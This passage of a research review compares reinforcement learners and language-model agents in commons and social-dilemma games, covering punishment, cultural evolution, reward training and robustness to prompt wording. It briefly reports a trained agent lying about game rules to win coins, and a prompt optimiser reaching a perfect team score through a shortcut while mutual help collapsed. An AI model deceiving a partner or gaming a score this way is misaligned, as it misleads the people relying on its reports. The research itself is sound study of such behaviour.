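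On the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than every other model, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better with selfish strategies, because altruistic villagers who didn't know how much the lake could supply sometimes fished so little that they starved.

In the example village rules, agents corrected their early overfishing. In the first round, the rules from both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o called for everyone to fish at full effort. DeepSeek-R1's rule had cut effort to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's lowered it gradually and reached 0.6 only by round 30. Gupta and colleagues say GPT-4o kept its targets essentially unchanged, which doesn't fit their own example. The apple field also recovered after overuse, but it did so because agents removed one another rather than because they followed a common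 limit.

### Removing imitation, voting and punishment

To see which parts of the loop mattered, Gupta and colleagues removed imitation, voting or both in runs with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average survival time across these models, both lakes and all starting strategies. The full version's figure is calculated from the other three and the overall average of 20.98 rounds, assuming that average weights all four versions equally.

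| Version | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Voting without imitation | 27.1 |
| Voting and imitation | about 23.0 |
| Imitation without voting | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Voting helped far more than imitation, and adding imitation to voting seems to have made outcomes slightly worse. Groups that started with selfish strategies and could vote but not imitate lasted 38.2 rounds on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents imitate short-term winners. In a fishery, the villager who fishes hardest looks the most successful until the fish run out, so an agent guided by payoffs will learn to overfish. Similarly, in the apple field's tragedy phase, agents trained on their own rewards became too good at harvesting.

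A shared rule gives each agent a limit to follow and some idea of what the others will do. It may have worked much like the sustainable limit in GovSim's universalization line, except that here the agents had to find the number themselves. But the benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds for the rule-following agents, which then depleted the lake faster. This matches the effect of disabling the time-out beam in the apple field, but it doesn't show that language agents need punishment, because the test didn't include any language agents.

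It is also unclear whether punishment was costly. Punishing has a cost in the prompt, but the parameter list sets that cost to zero. If the simulations used that value, there was no second-order free-riding to overcome. The rule-following agents are also described inconsistently. In the text, selfish agents punish less than altruistic ones, but the parameters give selfish agents a 40–50% chance of punishing a violation and altruistic agents at most 10%. Differences between selfish and altruistic groups could therefore come partly from how often they punished.

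### Passing strategies to the next generation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, selected agents by payoff, discarding those that earned least. Twelve copies of one model played a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round they formed random pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, decided how much to give the other. The recipient got twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles.

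No two agents meet twice, so only agents other than the recipient can repay a donor. They can do this because each donor sees what share of its own resources the recipient gave away in the previous round. The donor also sees what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. Helping someone because it makes others more likely to help you is called indirect reciprocity.

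Gifts compound over the 12 rounds. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units, but if every donor always gives everything, the average is 30,720. Yet a donor is always richer in the moment if it gives nothing, and it loses out later only if other agents give it less in response.

In Vallinder and Hughes's simulation, the six richest agents in each generation survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies and join the survivors in the next generation. The simulation runs for ten generations. An agent that receives in the last round has an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, and every agent is a final recipient once.

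The whole process ran five times for each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average resources grew over the generations, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. GPT-4o's resources declined in all five runs, though only slightly in absolute terms. Its agents also became less generous. In one pair of examples, a first-generation GPT-4o agent opened by donating 20% of its resources, and a tenth-generation agent opened with 6%. For Claude, the opening donation rose from 40% to 62%.

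Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs and failed in the other two. First-generation agents donated 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the runs where it grew, and 44% and 47% in the runs where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold to survive. Five runs are too few to establish this, but it fits the simple theory of guilt in Cleanup, in which guilt can sustain cooperation only if enough agents are already cooperating.

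Selection may not be the main reason the models differ. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Donations could therefore rise or fall because of how a model rewrites advice, even if selection had no effect. Choosing survivors at random would show how much of the change came from selection.

GPT-4o's decline in cooperation resembles the drift towards selfishness that Wang and colleagues saw when they selected reward networks by individual returns. Claude's cooperation increased under a similar rule, perhaps because its agents made better use of reputations. It increased less when donors could see only the recipient's last donation. Reinforcement learners in Cleanup also cooperated more when they could tell who had cleaned.

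### When agents could punish

In another version, a donor could spend some of its resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. With this option, groups of Claude agents ended somewhat richer, GPT-4o groups changed little, and Gemini groups became much poorer.

Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters. Each unit spent on punishment destroyed three in total, and later gifts could not double units that were already lost. The envious agents in Harvest wasted reward in a similar way.

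Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. That is about four punishments in five runs, which contain 7,200 encounters if both games in each generation count. So few punishments can hardly explain why the groups became richer. The threat of punishment may have helped, since the prompt included a warning to agents that others might punish them too, or Claude's runs may have gone better by chance. Results varied so much between runs that either explanation is possible.

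### Imitation in larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied imitation with newer models and far larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for three games and turned them into programs. The prompt asked for a "Collective" attitude for half of the programs and a "Selfish" one for the other half.

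The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a preferred model and attitude. After every four games, each user compared payoffs with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's choice if the peer had earned more. This pressure was mild, since even the largest possible payoff gap gave only a 73% chance of copying. The table shows the populations after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

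| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the disaster game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64. In groups of four, several Collective users sometimes ended up together by chance, and those groups could earn enough to be worth copying. Grouping cooperators together had also helped Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learners.

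The two columns for the public goods game differ in the return to each contributor as well as in group size. The multiplier was 2 in both, so a contributor got back 0.5 of each unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, and therefore lost much more of each unit in the large group. The result still describes a real problem for shared goods whose benefit per person shrinks as more people use them, but an experiment that held this return constant might find a smaller effect.

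Reinforcement learners show a similar pattern. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) found that groups of two to four learners in *Commons Harvest* maintained good outcomes in all five training runs. In larger groups, each agent bore less of the future loss from overharvesting, and the agents ate all the apples. The pressure towards overuse has the same source in both studies, but the learning differs. In the language-model study, the models wrote their programs once and never learned from the results. The population changed because simulated users switched to whatever earned higher payoffs.

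### Training on each agent's own reward

Piche and colleagues used rewards to change the model itself, as the 2017 apple-field simulation did. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

One game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that a model is less likely to recognise it. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls that are often worth different amounts to each of them.

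The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, which is worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets 100 points and the average is 50. In a single round, asking for all ten therefore gains the player with the losing hand 5 points and loses the other player 50. Over many rounds, both would score more if whoever had the losing hand asked for none.

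During training, a model plays several copies of the same game with identical random events, such as the hands in each round. The method scores each copy by comparing its return with the average of the others:

A_k = G_k − (sum of the other K − 1 returns)/(K − 1)

Here G_k is a player's discounted return in copy k, and K is the number of copies. Training makes choices with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Each player's score depends only on its own reward.

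This training led to greedy play in all three games and every model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models began with some cooperation, then drifted towards defection. In the two splitting games, Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would, then fell to that level. Llama and Gemma models started poorly and went directly to greedy play. Agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

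The Qwen runs in the splitting games look like the first two phases of the 2017 experiment, but without the recovery. The apple-field agents learned that removing a rival was immediately profitable. The Qwen players could not remove anyone, so they could only respond to greed by being greedy themselves.

The result is good evidence that a cooperative starting point does not protect a language model from the incentives in its training. Practising on the wrong games can have a similar effect. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents that went through a curriculum of social dilemmas earned over 27% less than agents with no training. The paper calls this "learned pessimism" and attributes it to the curriculum's emphasis on games where defection is the equilibrium.

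### What keeps trained agents cooperative

Piche and colleagues tried two changes to the reward signal. The first trains both players on the sum of their rewards, much as Mao and Perrault trained their agents on the group's total. The second is Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had used to encourage reciprocity in the apple field. The table gives Qwen-2.5-7B's average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

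| Trained on | Playing with its own kind | Playing with an agent trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Training on the summed reward produced almost perfect cooperation because it removed the conflict of interest, but a greedy partner could then earn 50.6 points while the cooperator earned 17.5. Guilty agents in Cleanup could be exploited in the same way. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but lost very little to greedy partners, who earned only 30.0 points. They cooperated with cooperators, punished a greedy partner by being greedy in return, and resumed cooperating when the partner did.

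Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent. A Qwen agent began to profit after about 50 training steps against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins. A new agent facing an opponent trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate, because that opponent made greed unprofitable.

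This kind of reciprocity doesn't always emerge. About two of the eight Qwen training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the splitting games.

A larger group would be harder because an agent can punish a defector in a two-player game by defecting, but an agent that stops contributing in a seven-player public goods game also hurts those who contributed. Fines and time-outs matter so much in groups because they penalize a single player. The apple-field agents trained with Advantage Alignment had a beam for this purpose, but Piche and colleagues' language agents have not played that kind of game.

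### Optimising a shared score

Learning from results can also help a group when the feedback measures everyone's success. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first program gave the group a reward of −1.01 per step. Three revisions based on the results raised the reward above 1, although no player could defect on its own.

A group's score can rise while its agents do less for one another. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which each agent has to avoid one unsafe option that only its partner can discover. To look it up, the partner pays a fee and gives up a chance to earn a reward of its own. The GEPA method then rewrote the prompt for Muse Spark 1.1 to raise a score that combined individual rewards and team success. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid to look up the unsafe option for their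 partner fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The optimised prompt relied on a shortcut: the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so agents could avoid it without help. When Malenfant broke this link, team success dropped to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success dropped to zero. Judged by the original score alone, the team would have looked perfectly cooperative. In other simulations, measuring cooperation by how long a resource lasts or how much a group earns can be similarly misleading.

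Some current models follow the incentives in this game closely without training. In a simplified version with a scripted partner, Malenfant varied both the fee k and the share of the team's reward that went to the helper. Helping raised the helper's own payoff only if that share was above 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped just below this threshold and always helped just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their written reasons sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner safe. None of Malenfant's training methods rewarded the helper's private payoff alone, so it is unknown whether these models would still help at a loss after the kind of training that made Piche and colleagues' models greedy.

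## Shared structure or shared design

Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy when trained on their own rewards, much as the learners in the apple field had. This agreement may come from shared structure, meaning that games with the same incentives lead any payoff-seeking agent toward the same behavior, however the agent works. It may also come from shared design, since many of the simulations are based on the same few laboratory experiments, researchers build the games so that defection is rewarded, and language models were probably trained on text about the results. Both explanations can be partly right, but they predict different outcomes when someone changes the payoffs or the wording.

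### Changing the incentives but not the wording

If structure explains the agreement, agents should behave differently when the payoffs change, even if the description of the game stays almost the same. For example, they should overuse a resource less when they bear more of the loss. Rewording a game without changing its payoffs should not change their behavior.

Reinforcement learners mostly fit the first prediction, and the second does not apply to them because they read no text. Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone, which learned restraint, and others in groups, which did not. In *Commons Harvest*, small groups of learners kept the apples from running out, while larger groups ate them all.

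Language agents respond to payoffs less reliably. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol helped its partner only when this raised its own payoff, but Claude Fable 5 usually helped even when this lowered its payoff. In a public goods game, o1-mini contributed less when the multiplier on contributions went up.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a more systematic test, in which twelve small open-weight models played five classic games. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder maximizing its own points should accept any offer. In an altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40. Each model responded to the same nine offers,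 from 10 to 50 points, in both versions.

R1-Distill, the only reasoning model, was also the only one to move its threshold to the right place. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted those of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. This threshold is close to people's typical one in the ordinary game, about a third of the total, but it lost the model points in the altered game.

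So incentives alone do not explain how these prompted agents behave. But this evidence comes from two-player bargaining, not a commons, and all twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Larger current models may follow payoffs more closely, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Bin Tareaf also tested a simple reinforcement learner in the same public goods game as the language models. Four agents played for ten rounds, and each got back 0.4 points for every point it contributed. People in such games typically start by contributing about half their endowment and end at about 15%. The learner's contributions fell by only 3% of the endowment. Of the eleven language models with enough runs, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. A program that followed a conditional cooperation rule dropped from 48% to 7%, much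 as people do.

This supports Fischbacher and Gächter's account of why people's contributions fall. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because ten rounds give a learner little to learn from, and the apple-field agents needed hundreds of episodes.

### Inherited measures and experiments

Piatti and colleagues say they follow Perolat and colleagues in using several measures of a group, because no single number describes a game with mixed incentives. Both papers use the same formula for equality, but they define other measures of the same name differently. Efficiency in the apple field, for example, is the group's reward per step, while in GovSim it is the catch as a share of the best possible catch.

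Shared measures can make very different outcomes look alike. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents averaged 90.7 out of 100 for equality across GovSim's three scenarios, although they used up the resource in the first month every time. GPT-4o groups, which did best overall, averaged 94.4. The measure depends only on how evenly agents divide what they take, so a group can score high whether or not the resource collapses.

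The games also share origins in earlier work on human cooperation. The apple field adapts experiments in which people moved a figure around a screen, earned money for the resources they collected and could pay to fine one another. GovSim's fishery draws on research into the norms of fishing communities, and its pasture on Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". The public goods game with two groups comes directly from the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Some researchers have worked on both reinforcement-learning and language-agent simulations. Edward Hughes, for example, led the inequity-aversion study of 2018 and co-wrote the donor-game study of 2024.

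Researchers already knew from human experiments that groups overuse shared resources and that sanctions can help, and they chose games in which this could happen again. The two literatures are therefore not independent discoveries of the same problem.

### Games built to make defection pay

A game is of little use for studying social dilemmas unless it tempts players to defect, so researchers make sure theirs does, as Hughes and colleagues did with Schelling diagrams. Some collapse is therefore expected, and when selfish learners exhaust a resource in such a game, the result mainly confirms that the designers built a real dilemma and that the agents learned to pursue their rewards.

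However, the design doesn't fully determine the outcomes. The 2017 learners could have stayed in the ruined field, as the PPO agents of Caftory and colleagues did. GovSim's rules didn't require DeepSeek-V3 to save the fishery or GPT-4o-mini to empty it. Recoveries, and differences between agents under the same rules, are more informative than the collapses.

A game's design also determines what careless play leads to. Random play leaves the apple field healthy but empties GovSim's lake, while naming large numbers cleans the house in GovSim's trash version. The early GovSim collapses are therefore weak evidence that incentives pushed reinforcement-learning and language agents the same way.

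### Settings that differ

The games differ more in their settings. The table compares six of the simulations with the human experiment on which the public goods game is based. The last column shows how many points a target loses for each point the punisher spends, ignoring any reward for punishing.

| Study | Group size | Length | Talk | What agents know about one another | Harm per point spent |
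|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, apple field | 12 | 1,000 steps, repeated over thousands of episodes | No | All others look alike | No points spent; target misses 25 steps |
| Hughes and colleagues, Cleanup and Harvest | 5 | 1,000 steps, repeated over many episodes | No | Each player's recent rewards | 50 |
| Köster and colleagues, poisonous berries | 8 | 1,000 steps, repeated over many episodes | No | Marks on those who broke a taboo | 1.75 |
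| Piatti and colleagues, GovSim | 5 | 12 months, played once | Yes | Names and past catches | No sanctions |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, public goods | 7 | 15 rounds, played once | No | Contributions, with identities reshuffled each round | 3 |
| Vallinder and Hughes, donor game with punishment | 12 | 12 rounds, over ten generations | No | Recent gifts, traced back up to three steps | 2 |
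| Gürerk, people | 12 | 30 rounds, played once | No | Contributions, with identities reshuffled each round | 3 |

Agents in GovSim can talk but cannot sanction each other, and the reverse is true in the reinforcement-learning games. If reinforcement learners recover through force and language agents through agreement, the actions available to them may fully explain the difference.

The ratio in the last column has a large effect on second-order free-riding. In the seven-player public goods game, at a ratio of 1.75 to 1, the other players have to spend nine tokens between them to cancel a lone free-rider's gain. At 3 to 1 they need six tokens, and at 10 to 1, the ratio in McKee and colleagues' version of Cleanup, they need two. At 50 to 1, the ratio in Harvest, one token is more than enough.

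In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to make harvesting sustainable. This could be because envy is a strong motive, but the fine in Harvest also takes 50 points from its target for every point the punisher loses, compared with 3 in the public goods game. One willing punisher can do far more at the higher ratio. Running Harvest with a weaker fine, or the public goods game with a stronger one, would show how much of the success came from the ratio.

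Even with the same punishment ratio, other settings can change the result. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, agents could also remove three points for each point they spent, but they could not reward one another. Most models punished often, with agents in the median model using punishment in 97% of runs, whereas the models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study preferred rewards. Punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Models that spent more on punishment tended to show larger falls in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84).

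This apparent reversal of the human result may partly reflect different starting points. Without punishment, people's contributions fall towards zero, which leaves plenty of room for punishment to raise them. Several of the language models already contributed nearly everything by the last round, so punishment could lower their contributions much more easily than raise them. The correlation also does not show whom the agents punished. If they often punished generous players, lower contributions would be an understandable response.

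### An attempt at a common baseline

Putting different agents into one well-understood game would remove many of these differences. *MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) attempts this with a 2013 model of a shared pasture, replacing the fixed rules that controlled the herders with language models. Each of the three agents sees the state of the grass, the size of its own herd and what the others are doing, then adds cows, removes some or keeps the same number. Researchers can vary one feature at a time by switching the agents' memory or messages on or off.

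Preliminary runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tuoti reports four recurring patterns of collapse, including "Defection Cascade" and "Overshoot-Panic". How soon these patterns began depended on the length of the agents' memory, whether the agents could communicate and the model's training.

These results are only a starting point. The online library that hosts the model has not reviewed it, and the May 2026 release corrected a mathematical error in the baseline agents' best-response rule. The baseline agents also follow a programmed rule rather than learning from rewards. Training a reinforcement learner on the same three moves would provide the comparison that the apple-field and GovSim experiments cannot.

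Tuoti also wants to find out whether language agents will develop sanctions that increase with repeated offences, as in many of the communities Ostrom studied. But the moves in the model's description do not include fines or exclusion, so agents could apparently only criticise an offender or retaliate by adding cows of their own.

### Whether models recognise the game

A language model that recognises a famous experiment might reproduce the published result without responding to the incentives. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to a study of the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose a name and score if they match, and the whole population may settle on one name. They gave 14 models the study's prompt ten times each and asked whether it reminded them of an existing theory. Most identified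 a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. The convention in the original study might therefore have come from the models' training data instead of their interaction.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their original study by arguing that recognising a game does not prove that recall determines how a model plays it. When asked whether they faced one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. An agent playing against one opponent should stick to its first successful name, which would prevent different pairs from agreeing on a common one. The researchers also found that a small group of agents committed to a new name could overturn an established convention, which should not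 happen if the models are following a fixed script.

They concede that recall may be a problem in the ultimatum game. In informal tests in early 2024, most models attributed their choices to the existing literature. Qwen3-32B's behaviour fits this explanation, since its threshold was close to the human value when the payoffs justified a higher one.

Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game gives some support to both sides. Six models settled on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. In the five models with detailed records, every early pair chose the first name on the list. The design could have produced this appearance of recall without negotiation, because every agent saw the names in the same order and the program also chose the first name whenever it could not read a reply. When each agent got its own random order, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions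 to settle. They still agreed on a name they all tended to prefer, but they had to interact to reach agreement.

The same study asked models whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. The public goods results are also evidence against simple recitation. Falling contributions are the best-known result of that game, but only one of eleven models reproduced this. Eight started close to the human average of half the endowment. They may have recalled the figure, but half is also an obvious choice for a model with no reason to give more or less. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in both the first and last rounds.

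A model that recognises a commons from reading about the tragedy of the commons might overuse the resource, as in the tragedy, or apply the lesson and hold back. GovSim's pasture is the scenario closest to Hardin's essay, so it should be the easiest to recognise. GPT-4-turbo did much worse there than in the fishery, while Claude-3 Opus did better. If recognition mattered, it did not affect all the models in the same direction.

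Studies of simpler games also disagree on how much models calculate and how much they recall. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games, where a table lists each player's payoffs, but much worse results on randomly generated ones. In the smallest games, the models' success fell from 34% to 10% when they were shown solved examples, which suggests that they copied a pattern from them. But *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) found that examples helped when they taught a model to search through the options systematically. With that method, models handled new payoffs in seven types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma.

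*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three reasons to think that models reason in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models face opponents that cannot have appeared in their training data, each developer's models have a distinct style, and the models' written explanations adapt to what opponents do. The first reason seems the strongest, because written explanations are unreliable and models could also differ in style because they recall different training text.

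### The same game in different words

Wording can have a large effect even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent's instructions described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. Only the layout of the instructions varied, between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table.

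GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with a bullet-point layout than with a paragraph layout. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test of DeepSeek-V3.2 alone would have missed the effect. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation in GPT-5.2, while changing how the agents saw the history of play usually shifted it by less than 10 points.

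Bin Tareaf separated changes in presentation from changes in content. Presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what agents were told, or other conditions such as group size, did so in 56 of 111. Most of the significant shifts therefore had an understandable cause, but the exceptions were large. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered it by 99 points, a larger drop than Li and Shirado saw when they made GPT-4o reason.

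These results are hard to reconcile with a purely structural explanation, which predicts that layout and order have no effect. Incentives may still matter, because an agent can respond to both its payoffs and its prompt. But the results mean that agreement between one language-agent experiment and one reinforcement-learning experiment could disappear if someone reformatted the instructions.

Reinforcement-learning results can also depend on the implementation. Replacing a deep Q-network with PPO was enough to prevent the apple field's recovery. Researchers studying either reinforcement learners or language agents therefore cannot treat a result from one implementation as a general result about the game.

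### What critics and defenders claim

The critics also complain more broadly that researchers rarely check for these problems. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations that used interacting language agents to represent human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. None included a sensitivity analysis to show which settings the results depended on, and most based their results on a single run.

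GovSim was not among the 35, and its five runs per scenario are better than the single run typical of that group. Another point from Larooij and Törnberg applies to it more directly. A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. For example, the apple field and the lake both collapsed, but the learners in the apple field had become too good at harvesting, while some language models at the lake probably just named large numbers.

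They also argue that language models remove one of the main advantages of older simulations. A model with a few simple rules may be unrealistic, but researchers can work out why it behaves as it does. Perolat and colleagues described their apple field as another simplified model with different assumptions, and did not claim it was more realistic than standard game theory. Their networks were not simple, but they could retrain the agents without the beam and see what changed. Nobody can easily retrain a large commercial language model without the text about fisheries in its training data.

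Defenders reply that every empirical method is sensitive to its settings. Ye and colleagues agree but argue that other fields have ways to deal with this, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable assumptions. They don't want researchers to abandon the simulations. They think a study that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, while one that explains a mechanism or recommends a policy needs much stronger ones. In response to the objection that full audits would be too expensive, they propose that researchers test the features most likely to affect their claim and state which ones they left untested. Results that pass such tests in several leading models would deserve more weight, though still less than evidence from people.

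Few results would meet Bin Tareaf's standards. Only the formation of conventions persisted under the changes in enough model families to count as robust, and no result matched human behavior closely enough to count as transferable. The plan deposited before the experiments did not include these grades. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) similarly describes methods for validating such simulations as "nascent".

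How much the objections matter depends on what a simulation is meant to show. If language agents stand in for people, a model's memory of past experiments is a serious problem, because the model may reproduce what researchers already believed. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that research affects people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts. But if the aim is to learn how language agents themselves would manage a shared resource, the experiment should test the effects of their training data, because deployed agents will have been trained on it too. Sensitivity to wording is a problem for both purposes, because a deployed agent's instructions will differ from the experimenter's.
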